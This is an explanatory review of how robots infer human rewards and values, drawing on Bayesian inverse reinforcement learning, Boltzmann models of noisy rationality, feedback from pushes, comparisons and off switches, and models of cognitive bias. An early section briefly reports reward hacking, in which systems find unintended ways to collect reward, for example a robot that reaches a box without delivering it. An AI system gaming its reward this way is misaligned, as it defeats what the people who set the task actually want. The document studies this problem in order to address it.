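# Learning human values by combining human-robot interaction, cognitive models and Bayesian uncertainty

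## What does each field contribute to learning what people want?

Reward learning is the part of robotics and artificial intelligence that tries to work out what a person wants from what they do and say, so that a machine can act on it. One line of work treats this as statistical inference and draws on three fields. Researchers in human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots work together, collect demonstrations, corrections and answers to questions for the machine to learn from, mostly through user studies. Psychology and cognitive science provide models of how people choose and how they err. Bayesian statistics provides a way to keep track of what the behaviour leaves uncertain. Andreea Bobu, who leads a robot-learning laboratory at MIT, describes her work as a mixture of these fields. She runs experiments and user studies with assistive robot arms and language models, and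 uses mathematical models of people, Bayesian inference and inverse reinforcement learning (explained below).

### Why hand-written objectives go wrong

The obvious alternative is to write down what the machine should do. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, designers do this with a reward function, a rule that gives each state or course of action a number for how much the person wants it. They usually calculate that number from features, which are measurable aspects of the task, such as the distance between a cup and a laptop, and they give each feature a weight. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one way of doing the task, and its reward is the sum of the weighted features over that sequence.

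The hard part of writing a reward is deciding how much weight to give each thing that matters. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave driving as an example of a task whose reward is hard to write down. A driver can list things that matter (speed, the gap to the car in front, a smooth ride) but would struggle to say how many seconds of delay one harsh lane change is worth. The designer has to decide anyway, because the reward is a single number. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the usual process, in which designers write an approximate reward, train the system, watch what it does, and edit the reward by hand to remove whatever encouraged the bad behaviour. The results can still disappoint. In an example from *RDA* (2026), a humanoid robot trained on a human-designed reward reached the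 box it was supposed to deliver but failed to deliver it.

Reward hacking occurs when a system finds an effective but unintended way to collect reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases where the scoring rule is flawed from cases where the rule is reasonable but a glitch in the training environment lets the system skip the challenge. The boundary is fuzzy, but it matters here because learning the reward from people only helps with a flawed scoring rule, and someone still has to fix glitches in the simulator.

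According to *RDA*, rewards written by language models match or beat those of human experts on standard walking and object-handling tasks. But *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) catalogues ways that these rewards, too, become misspecified, meaning they no longer match what the designer had in mind. A language model that works from a task description also has no access to trade-offs the description leaves out.

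### Running the problem backwards

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) does the reverse, starting from good behaviour and looking for the reward function it serves. This has an advantage over copying the behaviour, because a reward function carries over to new circumstances. A robot that copies somebody's arm movements will fail when the laptop is on the other side of the desk, while a robot that has learned the reward can plan a new path.

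Ng and Russell also identified the main obstacle, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. They called this degeneracy. A reward function that gives zero to everything, for example, fits any behaviour, because it makes all behaviours equally good. As a heuristic, they preferred a reward function under which the observed behaviour scores as far above the alternatives as possible. This yields one answer but does not show how many others would fit the data, and the method assumes that the demonstrator behaved optimally.

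Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept all the candidates and gave each a probability. Their starting point is Bayes' rule:

P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the values of the right-hand side for all the candidate reward functions must be rescaled to add up to one. P(reward) is the prior, the probability of a candidate before the person has done anything. P(reward | behaviour) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. P(behaviour | reward) is the likelihood, the probability that the person would act this way if they wanted what the candidate describes. A human model is a rule that gives this probability for every possible behaviour.

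Each field contributes part of the formula. Interaction with a person produces the behaviour. The human model is a psychological claim, even if the engineer who wrote it didn't think of it as one. Statistics combines the behaviour and the model with the prior and quantifies the remaining uncertainty.

A designer can put general knowledge about tasks into the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggested, for example, that the prior should favour rewards near zero when most situations matter little. For tasks with a goal, they suggested a prior that allows a few states with high reward among many with low reward. They also proved that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of theirs. That method returns the single most probable reward under one particular prior, provided that the demonstrator is optimal and the observer has seen what the demonstrator would do in every state.

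They tested the method without people, by generating random decision problems with between 10 and 1,000 states and simulating two kinds of imperfect demonstrator, one that had stopped learning a little too early and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered the true rewards more closely than Ng and Russell's did. This is good evidence that the calculation works when the demonstrator is a slightly flawed optimiser, but little evidence about whether a person is one. The formulation is still in use. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same prior, likelihood and posterior, and uses the remaining uncertainty to choose the situation in which the expert should give the next demonstration.

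### The Boltzmann model

Everything now depends on the human model, and one model dominates. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls it the typical choice:

P(option) ∝ exp(β × reward of the option)

In Boltzmann rationality, also called noisy rationality, the chance that a person picks an option grows exponentially with its reward, so better options are more likely but worse ones remain possible. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person's chance of making a mistake approaches zero. When a choice is one step in a longer task, Ramachandran and Amir replace the immediate reward with the total reward the person would get by taking that step and then acting optimally.

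Adding the same amount to every option's reward does not change the choice probabilities, because they depend only on differences in reward. β and the reward enter the formula only as a product, so choices alone cannot distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones. Researchers therefore have to fix either β or the scale of the rewards using something other than the choice data.

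The formula reached robotics from more than one field. Economists use it in choice models that go back to Daniel McFadden's 1973 work. These models assume that people always choose the option with the highest utility, but that the economist cannot observe part of each option's utility. If the unobserved parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the probability of each choice has exactly the exponential form. In this interpretation, the person makes no errors, and the noise represents what the observer does not know.

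Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived it from a principle of caution. They wanted a probability distribution over whole trajectories that contains, on average, as much of each feature as the demonstrations do (as many miles of motorway, as many left turns) and that is otherwise as uncommitted as possible. In information theory "uncommitted" means having high entropy, −Σ P log P. Maximising the entropy under those constraints, with one multiplier θ per feature, gives

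log P(trajectory) = θ · f(trajectory) + constant

where f(trajectory) is the list of feature totals. Taking exponentials gives P(trajectory) ∝ exp(θ · f), the Boltzmann model with θ as the reward weights and β folded into them. Nothing in this derivation refers to psychology. So the fact that economics and robotics ended up with the same expression is much weaker evidence about people than it might look.

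Ziebart and colleagues used real human data, over 100,000 miles of GPS traces they collected from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 features covering road type, speed, lanes and turns. On trips held back for testing, the most likely route under their model shared 78.8% of its distance with the route actually driven. The figure was 72.4% for the fastest route by expected travel time, and 77.3% for a model in the style of Ramachandran and Amir, which applies the exponential formula at each junction.

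That last gap is small, and it arises because the two methods define the driver's options differently. For example, a driver might have three equally good routes to a destination. At the first junction, one road leads to route 3 and the other leads to a fork between routes 1 and 2. If the driver chooses junction by junction, route 3 gets a probability of 50% and the other two get 25% each. If the driver chooses among whole routes, each gets a third. A designer who uses the Boltzmann formula therefore still has to decide what counts as an option. A lot of later work followed Ziebart. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) called a successor of Ziebart's method the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

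### The same equation in psychology

While roboticists were working out how machines could infer rewards, psychologists were studying how people infer one another's goals. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) proposed that an observer has a rough model of how other people plan and inverts it to infer their goals from their actions. The paper applies Bayes' rule to goals, using a Boltzmann model, including β, of how an agent with a given goal moves. Ramachandran and Amir published nearly the same mathematics that year, with reward functions in place of goals.

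Baker and colleagues tested the idea on people. In one experiment, 16 members of the MIT community watched a cartoon alien move around obstacles towards one of three marked goals and rated, partway along, where it was heading. In another, 16 different people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had been pursuing at an earlier point. The researchers compared the average ratings with several models. With β set to 0.5, a model in which the alien keeps one goal throughout correlated with people's ratings at 0.83 in the first experiment and 0.58 in the second. A model in which the alien had an even chance of switching goals at each step reached 0.94 and 0.95. Both models used Bayes' rule and the Boltzmann formula, but they differed in whether they assumed the goal could change. Adjusting β could not make up for the wrong assumption, and in the first experiment no setting raised the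 fixed-goal model's correlation above 0.83.

*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) distinguishes forward models, which predict behaviour from a person's goals and beliefs, from inverse models, which infer goals and beliefs from behaviour. Bayes' rule turns a forward model into an inverse one, so every robot that infers rewards this way contains a forward model of people. The alien experiments are evidence about the observer's inverse model. They suggest that people interpret others as roughly rational planners, but they don't show that people actually plan that way.

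Ho and Griffiths write that the assumption that people are rational "turns out to be false", as psychologists led by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began to document in the 1970s. Engineers keep the assumption, with some noise added, because once the rewards are known, the model predicts behaviour in situations nobody has studied, which a list of known biases cannot do. Psychologists have since produced more realistic models, but Ho and Griffiths tell engineers who ask for an up-to-date, ready-made model of human behaviour that none exists.

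They also point out that cognitive scientists want to explain how people infer so much from a few observations and a lot of background knowledge, a problem that suits Bayesian methods. Engineers have more often had large sets of expert trajectories and wanted methods that scale. A household robot seems closer to the cognitive scientists' case, because it may see its owner put down a cup only twice before it has to do the same.

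### A cup and a laptop

A small example shows how the human model affects the inference. A robot has to carry a cup across a desk with a laptop on it. Course slides from the University of Washington (2020) describe a similar task, in which a robot learns from demonstrations to hold a cup upright without moving it above electronics, using about 95 yes-or-no features. This example needs only one feature, whether the cup stays away from the laptop. Keeping it away is worth either 1 or 0 to the person, and the two values are equally likely under the prior. The person chooses between two paths that are otherwise equally good and takes the one that keeps the cup away from the laptop.

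Take β = 1. If keeping away is worth 1, the chance of this choice is e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 2.72 / 3.72, or 0.73. If it is worth 0, the paths are tied and the chance is 0.50. Bayes' rule then gives

0.73 × 0.5 / (0.73 × 0.5 + 0.50 × 0.5) = 0.59

so the probability that the person cares about the laptop rises from 0.50 to 0.59. With β = 3, the chance of the choice under the first hypothesis is 0.95, and the probability rises to 0.66. The table adds the extreme values of β and also what would have happened had the person carried the cup past the laptop.

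| Assumed β | Chance of keeping away if it is worth 1 | Chance if it is worth 0 | Belief that it is worth 1, after the person keeps away | Belief after the person goes past the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| very large | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

The person did the same thing in every row, but how much the robot learns from it depends on β, which the designer chose beforehand. At β = 0 the robot learns nothing, because it assumes the person chooses at random. However large β is, one observation cannot raise the robot's belief that the person cares about the laptop above two thirds, since somebody who does not care would keep away half the time. After three such choices, the belief rises to 0.76 with β = 1 and 0.87 with β = 3. The last column is more worrying, because a person who does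 care about the laptop but reaches past it once, in a hurry, lowers the belief to 0.35 with β = 1 and 0.09 with β = 3.

This difference can change what the robot does. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the plan with the smallest expected loss is the best plan for the average reward under the posterior. So after the person has kept away from the laptop once, the robot should plan as if keeping away were worth 0.59 if β = 1, or 0.66 if β = 3. If the extra time on the safe path carries a penalty of 0.62 on the next trip, the robot with β = 1 carries the cup past the laptop and the robot with β = 3 goes round.

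### Rewards, preferences and values

Such a robot learns a reward function for one task, which is much less than a person's values. A preference is a comparison, such as wanting one path more than another. A reward function condenses many such comparisons into numbers. Values are the larger aims and principles behind them, which also bear on whether the task is worth doing and who else it affects. Ziebart and colleagues supposed that drivers weigh time, safety, stress and fuel, but the costs they learned from taxi data were for turns and types of road. Similarly, a robot that keeps cups away from laptops has not learned whether its owner would mind it reading the screen. The literature often treats preferences, rewards and values as the same thing. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), for example, defines the problem of aligning a robot's values with a person's as a game in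 which both are rewarded according to the person's reward function. Ho and Griffiths list values, norms, habits and emotions among the mental states that inverse reinforcement learning has not typically dealt with, though cognitive scientists have begun to include some of them in models of inverse planning.

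## How can different kinds of human behaviour count as evidence about one reward function?

The person in the cup example only chose a path. People who share a desk or a kitchen with a robot also push it, answer its questions, tell it to be careful and occasionally hit the off switch. All of this seems to carry information about what they want, but applying Bayes' rule requires the likelihood of each behaviour under a given reward function. It isn't obvious how to calculate that for hitting an off switch, because reward functions score trajectories and pressing a switch isn't a trajectory.

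### Options and groundings

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a recipe for turning such behaviour into a likelihood. The designer writes down the set of options the person could have chosen from, including options that nobody mentioned. A grounding function, ψ, then maps each option to robot behaviour, either one trajectory or a probability distribution over several. The Boltzmann model does the rest:

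P(option c | reward r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every option c′ in the set. If an option maps to several trajectories, r(ψ(c)) is their average reward.

| What the person does | What they could have done | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a task | Any possible trajectory | The trajectory itself |
| Answers a comparison | Pick either of the two trajectories on show | The trajectory itself |
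| Pushes the arm | Any push, in any direction | The planned trajectory, bent by the push |
| Switches the robot off | Press the switch or do nothing | Staying put from that moment on, or finishing the planned trajectory |
| Says a sentence | Any instruction that makes sense in the setting | All trajectories that obey the instruction, each equally likely |

The comparison is the only row where the person is shown the options. In the other rows, the designer has to guess what options the person was choosing from, and a wrong guess distorts what the robot infers.

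To apply the recipe to an off switch, suppose the robot is carrying the cup towards the laptop. The prior and the value of keeping the cup away are the same as before, and the delivery is worth 0.5. Someone who cares about the laptop gets 1 from stopping the robot and 0.5 from letting it go on. With β = 3, they press the switch with probability e³ / (e³ + e^1.5), or 0.82. Someone who doesn't care gets 0 from stopping the robot and 0.5 from the delivery, so they press it with probability 0.18. One press therefore raises the belief that the person cares from 0.50 to 0.82. One demonstration with the same β raises it only to 0.66. The press is stronger evidence because someone who doesn't care about the laptop has little reason to give up a delivery.

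Sentences are harder to interpret, because a robot can obey an instruction without doing what the person wanted. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot told not to go into the water can obey by never moving. Suppose the person could also have said "stay where you are", and that the robot can stand still, walk round the water to a goal, or wade through it. Suppose also that the action the person wants is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. If the person wants the robot to stand still, "stay where you are" has a reward of 1, while the instruction about the water has a reward of only 0.5, because it allows both standing still and walking round. If the person wants the robot to walk round, the rewards are 0 and 0.5. With β = 3, the chance of hearing the instruction about the water is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, so hearing it favours walking round over standing still.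 Jeon and colleagues note that this calculation is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard account of how listeners work out what a speaker meant from what else the speaker could have said.

The same method also applies to behaviour the robot never saw. An untrodden carpet beside a well-used path suggests that people have been avoiding the carpet. Here the options are the possible states of the room, and each state stands for the histories that would have produced it.

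### Learning from a push

Of the behaviours in the table, physical correction needs the most elaborate grounding, which roboticists had worked out before the general recipe existed. Robots that work near people commonly use impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a spring. It gives way when pushed and returns to its planned path when released. If the arm is carrying a mug too high above the table, the person has to keep pushing it down until the trip ends. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017) that the push is evidence that the robot has the wrong reward function, and that the robot should correct that function before the trip ends.

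Write ξ_R for the planned trajectory, Φ(ξ) for the list of feature totals along a trajectory, and θ for the reward weights, so that the reward is θ · Φ(ξ). A push touches only one point of the path, so the method spreads it along the rest:

ξ_H = ξ_R + μ A⁻¹ U_H

U_H is the person's push at the moment they apply it and zero at all other times. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads it smoothly over neighbouring points, so that the path bends instead of developing a kink, and μ sets how far it bends. The method treats the bent path, ξ_H, as the one the person wanted. The likelihood is a Boltzmann model with a penalty for effort:

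P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ∝ exp(θ · Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

To turn this into a probability, the robot would have to divide by an integral over every path the person might have wanted, which takes too long while the arm is moving. Bajcsy and colleagues approximated the integral using only the neighbourhood of the planned path, which leaves

P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ≈ exp(θ · [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)] − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

For the prior they used a bell curve centred on the robot's initial weights θ₀, with a width set by α. The most probable weights after a series of pushes are then the ones that maximise

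θ · Σ[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)] − ‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2α

The effort penalty has dropped out because it doesn't depend on θ. Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = θ₀ + α Σ[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)], or, one push at a time,

θ_new = θ_old + α [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

If the bent path brings the mug closer to the table than the planned path, the robot increases its weight on closeness to the table in proportion to the difference. It then replans with the new weights.

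The rule is fast because it takes shortcuts. The likelihood term grows without limit as θ grows, so only the prior stops a single push from producing enormous weights, and α is really a learning rate. The robot also keeps one best guess and no posterior, so it cannot measure how uncertain that guess is. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) compared the fast rule with a fuller solution that tracks probabilities, in a simulation small enough to run both. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumes, normalised regret (the reward lost compared with the ideal) was 0.62 with the fast rule and 0.55 with the fuller solution.

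Bajcsy and colleagues tested the rule on ten people with technical backgrounds, who worked with a seven-jointed arm. The arm tilted a cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop, and participants had to correct it. Each person tried each task twice with the learning robot and twice with an impedance-controlled one. Learning reduced the force people applied (F(1,116) = 86.29), the time they spent pushing (F = 75.52) and the error in the feature they were trying to correct (F = 21.85), all with p < 0.0001. On seven-point scales, ratings of how well the robot understood them rose from 1.70 to 5.10, and ratings of collaboration rose from 1.80 to 4.80. Participants did not find the learning robot any more predictable, and one remarked that after a hard enough push it seemed to "fall into another mode".

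These effects are large, but the comparison was with a robot that could not learn. The researchers also chose the objective, showed participants the desired path beforehand, and left the robot only one weight to learn. So the study shows that people can quickly teach a robot a known objective by pushing it, but not that the robot would discover a preference the researchers hadn't planned for.

Someone who pushes a robot's arm to lower a cup may also tilt the cup by accident. Losey and colleagues therefore tried a variant of the learning rule that updates only the feature the push changed most. They compared it with the original rule in a study where 12 people corrected either the cup's height alone or both its height and its tilt. The variant made fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks, and it learned better final weights when both features were wrong. When only the height was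 wrong, however, it learned the height less accurately than the original rule, presumably because some pushes changed the tilt more and the robot learned nothing about height from them. The variant did not significantly change how hard or how long people pushed.

### Multiplying the evidence

Once every behaviour has a likelihood, the robot can combine them by multiplication:

P(all the behaviour | r) = P(c₁ | r) × P(c₂ | r) × … × P(cₙ | r)

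Each factor has its own option set and grounding, and can have its own β. In the cup example, a demonstration that keeps away from the laptop multiplies the odds that the person cares by 0.95 / 0.50, or about 1.9. A press of the off switch multiplies them by 0.82 / 0.18, or about 4.5. Together they turn even odds into about 8.5 to 1, a belief of 0.90.

Multiplying the likelihoods of different behaviours is only correct if the behaviours are independent once the reward is known. People often need several pushes to fix one fault, and *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues that a robot loses information if it treats those pushes as independent. In the paper's motivating example, robot arms have to move a bag past some cabinets without squashing it. A person might pull one arm clear of a cabinet, squash the bag in the process, and then move the other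 arm to correct this. Taken alone, the first pull would suggest that the person doesn't mind squashing the bag.

Jeon and colleagues point out that a person who reaches for the off switch has also chosen not to push the robot's arm or speak. That choice of feedback is itself evidence that the simple product leaves out.

Learning from several sources also poses a computational problem. According to *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), robots that do this have needed either prior information about the possible tasks or reinforcement learning to find the best trajectory. Both are inconvenient while a person is physically interacting with the robot.

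The best-known combination starts with demonstrations and refines the result with comparisons. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, by Bıyık and colleagues, is one paper that uses it. Demonstrations come first because each one counts as better than every other trajectory and can therefore rule out many reward functions at once. But two similar reward functions often have the same best trajectory, so further demonstrations won't separate them. A comparison can do so by showing the person two trajectories that the reward functions rank differently.

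Jeon and colleagues tested the order with a simulated robot that picked whichever type of feedback had the highest expected information gain, the amount by which an answer should reduce the robot's uncertainty. In the environments they tried, the robot picked demonstrations early on and comparisons later, which matched the order designed by hand. This result depends on how reliable the person giving the feedback is.

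### One β for everything

Steering a robot arm with a joystick is harder than saying which of two videos looks better, so people should make more mistakes in demonstrations than in comparisons. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work had mostly ignored this difference, either leaving out the rationality parameter β (which sets it to 1) or using the same value for all feedback.

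The choice of β matters most when two pieces of evidence conflict. Suppose the person carries the cup past the laptop in a clumsy demonstration, and later switches the robot off when it does the same. With β = 3 for both, the robot ends up with a probability of 0.30 that the person cares about the laptop, because it treats the demonstration as strong evidence. If the designer sets β to 0.5 for demonstrations and leaves it at 3 for the off switch, the same behaviour gives a probability of 0.77, so the robot concludes that the person probably does care.

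Ghosal and colleagues measured the effect in a simulated ten-by-ten grid of coloured squares, where the reward function gives each of four colours a value. To estimate β for each type of feedback, they had a simulated person give feedback five times on each of four known reward functions. They then inferred an unknown reward function from five new pieces of feedback. The fitted β worked about as well as the true one, and much better than a default of 1 when the simulated person was very unreliable.

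Overestimating β, the person's level of rationality, did more harm than underestimating it. If the person never errs, no reward function fits their behaviour better than the true one, whatever β the robot assumes. If they do make a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function is at most exp(−β × gap), where the gap is the reward they lost through the mistake. With a gap of 1, that limit is 0.37 at β = 1 and 0.007 at β = 5. A robot that overestimates β can therefore nearly rule out the true reward function after one mistake, and Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who are unsure of β to guess low.

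Underestimating β is a problem when the robot also chooses which type of feedback to request. In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops. A default of 1 makes comparisons look less reliable than they are, and using the right β to choose the feedback was particularly important in this simulation.

The simulations also suggest that the advice to start with demonstrations doesn't always hold. Even when β was the same for every type of feedback, comparisons were more informative when β was low, and demonstrations were more informative only when it was higher. An unreliable person who can choose among all possible trajectories will often pick one that reveals very little, while a comparison limits them to two options that the robot has chosen because the answer will be informative.

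In a user study with the same grid, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations difficult by using slippery controls. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot chose between the two types of feedback. The slippery controls made these results largely predictable, and seven people is a very small sample. The calibration step is also awkward outside a laboratory, because someone has to teach a person a known reward function before asking for feedback about it.

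### More types and more environments

Most of these experiments used two or three types of feedback. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (each a score for a group of similar situations and actions) and comparisons between descriptions. They trained neural-network reward models in ten simulated environments, including robot walking and motorway driving, with 10,000 examples per dataset, and then trained agents on the learned rewards.

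With error-free feedback, some types matched an expert agent in three of the environments. In others, such as a swimming robot and a four-legged "ant", the results were much worse than with the true reward. The two description-based types generally did best, though demonstrations worked better for the swimmer.

A computer generated all of the feedback from the true reward function, which probably makes descriptions look more useful than they would be with real people. The simulated person sorts situations and actions into thousands of groups and reports the average true reward of each, which no human could do. The study is stronger evidence that reward models can learn from all six types of feedback than that it is worth asking people for descriptions.

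In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (July 2026) studied a teacher who already knows the reward function and wants to convey it with as little feedback as possible. They let β go to infinity, so that each piece of feedback rules out every set of weights that disagrees with it, rather than shifting probabilities. With five queries of a single type, demonstrations left the smallest range of possible weights and emergency stops the largest. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest range, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. Comparisons can eventually rank all the trajectories, while perfect demonstrations can only show which ones are best.

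This agrees with the usual practice of starting with demonstrations, but only for a teacher who makes no mistakes. For the unreliable people in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, comparisons are better from the start.

Larian and colleagues also proved that even unlimited feedback in a single environment can leave the reward function ambiguous. For example, a robot that only works at a desk without a laptop can't learn what its owner thinks about cups near laptops, however many trips the owner corrects. Their algorithm first picks environments that rule out different reward functions, then picks feedback that takes little effort within each. For the same budget, it produced lower regret in new environments than spreading the teaching evenly.

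### Could the formalism ever be wrong?

The designer chooses the options, the grounding, the features and β, which leaves enough freedom to model almost any behaviour as roughly rational for some reward function. For example, a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person did and 0 to everything else fits anyone's behaviour.

People can reward or punish a robot by giving it a +1 or a −1. Experiments showed that people judge a robot against what they expected of it, so Jeon and colleagues let a −1 stand for the trajectory the person had expected, rather than taking it literally to mean that the robot's trajectory was bad. This change is sensible, but it's hard to think of a finding that they couldn't have accommodated in the same way. Metz and colleagues also changed an option set, treating a demonstration as a choice over random behaviour because this worked better than comparing it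 with other imperfect attempts. That is a good engineering reason, but it has nothing to do with what a person giving a demonstration has in mind.

The objection seems right if reward-rational choice is meant as a theory of human behaviour. But Jeon and colleagues offer it only as a recipe for building models, and they accept that it won't suit every type of feedback. A model built from the recipe can be wrong, because once the designer has fixed its parts, it gives a probability for everything the person might do.

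Ghosal and colleagues found such a failure when they simulated people with systematic biases. Some were strongly optimistic and planned as though good outcomes were much more likely than they are. None of the many reward functions the researchers tried made the Boltzmann model fit this behaviour well, and fitting β did not help. Fitting β did help a lot with other biases. For simulated people who were both short-sighted and fixated on the most intense moments, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with a correct model of the biases, where 1 is as bad as acting at random.

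A model that fits people's behaviour well can also mislead the robot. When the simulated people were extremely short-sighted, the Boltzmann model matched their behaviour closely, but the robot still inferred a worse reward function than it would have with the correct model. Nearly all the candidate reward functions fitted the behaviour equally well, so the robot could not identify the true one.

A tougher test would be to learn a reward function from a person's pushes and see how well it predicts their answers to comparisons. If one reward function underlies both, the predictions should be more accurate than those of a model that treats the two separately. The user study by Ghosal and colleagues was a partial version of this test, since they estimated each person's β from four reward functions and used it to infer a fifth. But they had assigned all five reward functions, so the study couldn't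 show whether people's own preferences are consistent in this way.

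## Which models of human decision-making can replace the assumption of noisy rationality?

According to Ho and Griffiths, an engineer should want a model of human decisions to be accurate, meaning that it predicts well what people do in the situation at hand, and general, meaning that it also applies where nobody has collected data. Improving one has tended to worsen the other. Expected utility theory, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total, is general but inaccurate. The list of known biases predicts behavior better but applies to fewer situations.

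For reward learning, the model must also make different predictions for people who want different things. A model that correctly predicts that somebody will carry a cup round a laptop is little help unless it also predicts what they would have done if they didn't care about the laptop.

### Biases as changes to one equation

One way to stay general is to start from the mathematics of ideal planning and alter it piece by piece. The Bellman equation describes ideal planning:

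V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) is the value of being in situation s. For each action a, the planner adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of each situation s′ that could follow, then averages these sums, weighted by the probabilities P. V(s) is the highest of these averages. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. V appears on both sides of the equation, so a computer starts from a guess and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing.

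Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, expressed a range of known biases as changes to the parts of this equation.

| Part of the equation | Bias | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the maximum over actions | Random slips | An average that favours better actions replaces the maximum, with β setting how strongly |
| The probabilities P | Illusion of control | Each probability becomes Pⁿ, rescaled so that they add up to one |
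| The probabilities P | Optimism or pessimism | Each probability becomes P × exp(ω × (r + γV)), rescaled in the same way |
| The reward r | Loss aversion | A gain of x counts as log(1 + x), and a loss of x as −c × log(1 + x) |
| Adding present and future reward | Fixation on the most intense moment | The larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV replaces the sum |
| The discount factor γ | Short-sightedness | γ shrinks, or the planner looks only a fixed number of steps ahead |

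Suppose a person can carry a cup of coffee over a laptop or around it. Going around is worth 0. Going over saves time, so it is worth 1 if nothing spills, but there is a 10% chance of a spill, which is worth −20. The shortcut is therefore worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 on average, and an ideal planner goes around. An optimist with ω = 0.1 plans as if the chance of a spill were 1.3%, which makes the shortcut worth 0.72, so they take it. Someone with an illusion of control of n = 2 plans as if the chance were 1.2% and also takes the shortcut. A short-sighted person does the same if the coffee would reach the keyboard only after the period they plan for.

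Loss aversion should push people the other way, but in this version it does so only if it is strong. The logarithm shrinks the spill from 20 to 3.0 but the saved time only from 1 to 0.7, so a person goes round only if c is above about 2. A designer who chose this formula because it is called loss aversion, and set c to 1, would have modelled a reckless person.

Models with these biases are as general as ideal planning, because the altered equation predicts behavior for any reward function and any task whose rules the robot knows. Chan and colleagues simulated all their biased people, since researchers can't assign a bias to a volunteer or look up the volunteer's true reward function. Their results therefore don't show how accurately the biases describe real people. A robot that knew exactly which bias a simulated person had often learned more from them than from a perfectly rational person,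 but real people have mixtures of biases, some of which nobody has described yet.

The amount of computation also grows quickly with each added bias. The paper's random test problems had 64 candidate reward functions. If a robot has to consider ten strengths for each of two biases as well, it must solve 6,400 planning problems before it can interpret a single action.

### Small risks that count for more

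The loss aversion in the table borrows from prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to describe how people choose between gambles. The full theory also changes how probabilities enter a decision. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, applied it to robots that move among pedestrians, where collisions are rare but serious. In their version, a probability p counts as

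w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^δ)

With the exponent for losses, δ = 0.69, the formula weights a 1% risk as if it were 5.7%. Tversky and Kahneman estimated this exponent for a slightly different formula, which weights a 1% risk as about 4%. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but both formulas give small risks several times their actual weight.

A robot that assumes people maximise expected utility will mistake this exaggeration of risk for a stronger dislike of the outcome. Suppose, leaving out the theory's other adjustments, that a person minds a collision as much as a 100-minute delay. To avoid a 1% risk of collision, an expected-utility maximiser would wait one minute, but a person who counts the risk as 5.7% would wait almost six. From that wait, the robot would infer that the person minds a collision as much as a 570-minute delay. At a crowded doorway with a 20% risk, it would then accept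 a delay of 114 minutes, while the person, who counts the risk as about 25%, would accept only 25 minutes.

Tung and colleagues tested whether a robot could avoid this error by estimating the person's attitude to risk along with the reward weights. Their simulated robot had seven possible actions, such as slowing down or turning left. They ran each action 50 times in every scene to see how pedestrians might react, and described the outcomes by five features, including clearance and collisions. Simulated users then compared pairs of actions. When the users followed prospect theory, the learner that allowed for it chose better actions in new scenes than the learner that assumed expected utility. When the users followed expected utility, the learner that assumed it did better because it had less to estimate from the same answers.

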